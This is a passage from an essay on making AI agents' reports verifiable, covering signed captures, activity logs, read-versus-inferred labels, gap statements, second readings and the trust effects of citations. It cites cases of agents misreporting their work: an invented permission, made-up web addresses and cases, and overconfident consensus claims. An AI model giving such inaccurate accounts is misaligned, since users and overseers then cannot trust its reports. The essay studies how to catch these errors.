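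The rule also suggests that an agent shouldn't summarise a source short enough to quote in full. A year of readings is too bulky to examine conveniently, but the landlord's statement about dogs is one line long, so the agent might as well copy it out.

In litigation, however, a party who receives a damaging summary has a lawyer with a strong motive to compare it with the originals. The tenant faces no opposing party when she reads her report, and the originals protect her only if she or someone else looks at them.

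### Cryptographic proof of the capture

A saved page or photograph is easy to alter, so a person who wasn't there may want proof that it is genuine. The C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or program attach a signed record to a file, giving its origin and any edits. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone later changes the picture, its hash will no longer match the signed one.

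A saved copy of a web page doesn't prove to a third person what the site sent. A browser and a secure website share secret keys that protect their messages from outsiders, and the user could use those keys to forge a message from the site. TLSNotary brings another party into the connection and divides the user's keys with it, so that the user can't forge the site's messages alone. The user can then prove that particular words came from the site and keep the rest of the page private.

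Both methods strengthen the capture, the part of the process most like a photograph. If the landlord later denied having written "considered case by case", the tenant could prove those words were on the page. But the proof would be just as good if her agent had wrongly reported "dogs allowed", because it covers only what Wilson calls the register, not the rendering.

A signature also does not show that the source was accurate. A signed photograph may show a computer screen displaying a false picture, and a signed temperature log may come from a probe left in a glass of iced water. A TLSNotary proof also depends on the notary being independent of the user, because the two can forge a page if they collude.

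American evidence law makes a similar distinction. Rule 902(14) lets a party use "a process of digital identification", usually a comparison of hashes, to authenticate data copied from a device. This establishes that the copy is accurate, but a party who wants to use a summary of the data must still satisfy Rule 1006.

An agent's maker could also sign the report itself. The signature would stop the maker from denying that its system produced the report, so the tenant would have someone to complain to, but it wouldn't make the report more accurate.

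### Activity logs

An activity log records each page the agent opened, each search it ran and what came back, so it can include pages the report never mentions. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research showing that the pages AI search systems visit differ from those they cite, and warns against treating the citations as a full record.

Hirsch and colleagues used such logs to catch invented web addresses by comparing the addresses in each report with those the system had retrieved. They also traced unsupported sentences back through the agents to find where each fault arose. In AI-Q, the agent that wrote the final report was responsible for 84.7 per cent of the faults in it, although the agents that supplied its notes made mistakes more than twice as often. The method may exaggerate the final agent's share, because it starts from the final report and stops at the first agent found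 at fault. If the final agent dropped a citation from a claim that another agent had invented, the fault would be counted against the final agent.

Keeping a log makes a report more like accountable testimony, though it is mainly the developer who can use the log to answer a complaint. Suppose the tenant complains about the word "allowed". The log might show that the model received the full sentence and changed it, or that a second model had already shortened the answer to "Yes, €300". The developer would fix these two faults in different places, and without a log couldn't tell from the complaint which one to fix.

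Software has to record the log as events happen, because an account the model writes afterwards is only another agent report. Even a complete log shows only what the model received and produced, not why it wrote "allowed".

A report can also agree with its records and still be wrong. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared an AI-written research report with the code, settings, citation files and measurements behind it. The audit found no substantive mismatch, but according to the paper, this doesn't replace checking each claim.

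### Labels for what the agent read and inferred

A good witness separates what she saw from what she concluded. If the agent's report did the same, it would mark "€300" as read and "dogs allowed" as inferred, and the tenant would know to ask the landlord about dogs.

Al Kalbani and colleagues asked their three tools to each write an overview of the 102 papers and label every statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across papers. Two experts who reviewed the overviews found the labels unclear. The instructions hadn't defined an inference across papers, so Codex and Claude Code each made up its own definition, and NotebookLM had none.

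A clearer definition would help, but the model would still be labeling its own wording. An agent that misreads "considered" as permission will probably label "allowed" as something it read. Ordinary software can apply a cruder rule that marks words as read only if they appear in the capture and marks the rest as the agent's wording. Since "allowed" isn't in the capture, the software labels it correctly regardless of how the model interpreted the text.

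The crude rule would mark "your dog would need the landlord's approval" as the agent's wording, even though it is a faithful paraphrase. It would also pass two copied phrases that are misleading together, such as a statement about dogs next to a deposit that applies to all tenants. The label is therefore a reason to check a phrase but is not evidence that the phrase is wrong.

### Statements of what the agent didn't find or read

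"The page has no limit on the dog's size" is a stronger claim than "I found no limit", which is stronger than "half of the page didn't load". A report that doesn't mention a size limit could come from an agent in any of these three situations.

In the literature searches that Al Kalbani and colleagues ran, Claude Code found 15 of the 102 papers on the open web and 79 after one of the researchers logged in to a university library. Before the login, it found none of the 11 papers in the American Meteorological Society's journals, whose website blocked it as an automated visitor. The website did not block Codex, which found 8 of them. Some older papers in another journal were online only as scanned images, so no text search could find the phrase in them. A user who received only the list of 15 papers might have concluded that few others existed.

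Telling a model to admit such gaps isn't enough. The instructions for the overviews required the words "Not established by the provided sources" wherever evidence was missing, and forbade claims of consensus that the papers didn't demonstrate. NotebookLM still reported "absolute consensus" on one point, and the reviewers thought all three tools were too confident about where the papers agreed.

Software can report some gaps more reliably than the agent can, because it can count. A line such as "72 of 144 readings received" would come from the file itself and would work like the edge of a photograph. The count can't show whether the agent understood the readings it received. It is also less useful for web pages, because software may not know how long the complete page should be.

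### Independent second readings

A second reading of an agent's report can work like asking a second reporter to confirm a story or like repeating a laboratory measurement, depending on who or what does the reading.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) supplied AI systems with papers and examined 38 claims that a paper closely matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the claims. When the systems checked the claims themselves, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones, which raised the share of correct claims from 32 per cent to 64 per cent (9 of the remaining 14). The sample is small, but it suggests that having a model recheck claims can help when it has the source, which ChatGPT did not have when the lawyer asked it to confirm cases it had invented.

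Models are still unreliable judges of whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight of them on a deliberately hard test, in which only 18.4 per cent of the citations supported their claims. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 means the judge accepted all the good citations and no bad ones. The differences between the judges were within the margin of error, so paying for the strongest model might not have helped.

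Human experts catch errors that no comparison with the source would reveal. One overview of the plume papers described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the papers do. A reviewer knew this was wrong because the original definition has warm, dry air above a moist layer.

For the rental page, the second reader should receive the capture and the question but not the first report, so that it can't just repeat "allowed". If it answers "at the landlord's discretion", the tenant knows to look at the page herself. Agreement is weaker evidence if both readers share the same expectations.

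### Reading time, privacy and false reassurance

People use agents to save time, and every feature that invites them to check an agent's report uses up some of the time saved. When Hirsch and colleagues asked graduate students to compare sentences from AI-Q with the material behind them, each sentence took about ten minutes. At that pace, checking a thirty-sentence report would take five hours. One user interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush. Interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort.

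Features that put the evidence in the report itself therefore require the least effort from the reader. A quoted line about dogs or a peak temperature takes a few seconds to read. Ouyang and Narechania found that students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, so a preview that shows the supporting sentence should reach more people than a link. Links, full captures and activity logs are better suited to readers who already have a reason to doubt the report.

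A fuller record, however, exposes more private information. An agent that works in the tenant's own browser may be logged in to her accounts, and its screenshots could include her address or her messages to other landlords. The access that let Claude Code find 79 papers instead of 15 would, on a rental site, put more of her private life into the log. Deleting captures after a few weeks limits the harm, but a dispute about the flat may start after that. Keeping only a hash of the page protects her privacy, but no one can recover the page's contents from it. A sensible compromise is to keep the passages the report relied on and delete the rest, though this also deletes the evidence of anything the agent overlooked.

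These features can also make people trust a report that doesn't deserve it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the citations were taken at random from other people's questions.

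People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 per cent), even counting hovering over the citation number to see the web address. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

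Even the relevant citations in this experiment were added after the chatbot had answered. The researchers searched the web for each finished answer and attached the top results. People therefore trusted an answer more because of pages that had played no part in producing it, although on the trace view such pages gave them no added reason to trust it.

Other experiments are less worrying. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer, some with source icons or a confidence rating. These features had small effects on people's first impressions, but the effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. The citation finding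 is compatible with Ding and colleagues' result, because they measured how much people trusted answers, not whether they trusted the wrong ones.

People who do check may stop too soon. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some participants checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, and that others treated one agreeing source as enough. One remedy, mentioned in *VArify* (2026), is an interface that delays the answer or asks users for their own judgment first. An agent could show the tenant "dogs considered case by case, deposit €300" and ask what she takes it to mean before giving its own reading. A citation marker such as "[1]" after "dogs allowed" would probably have made her trust the mistake a little more.
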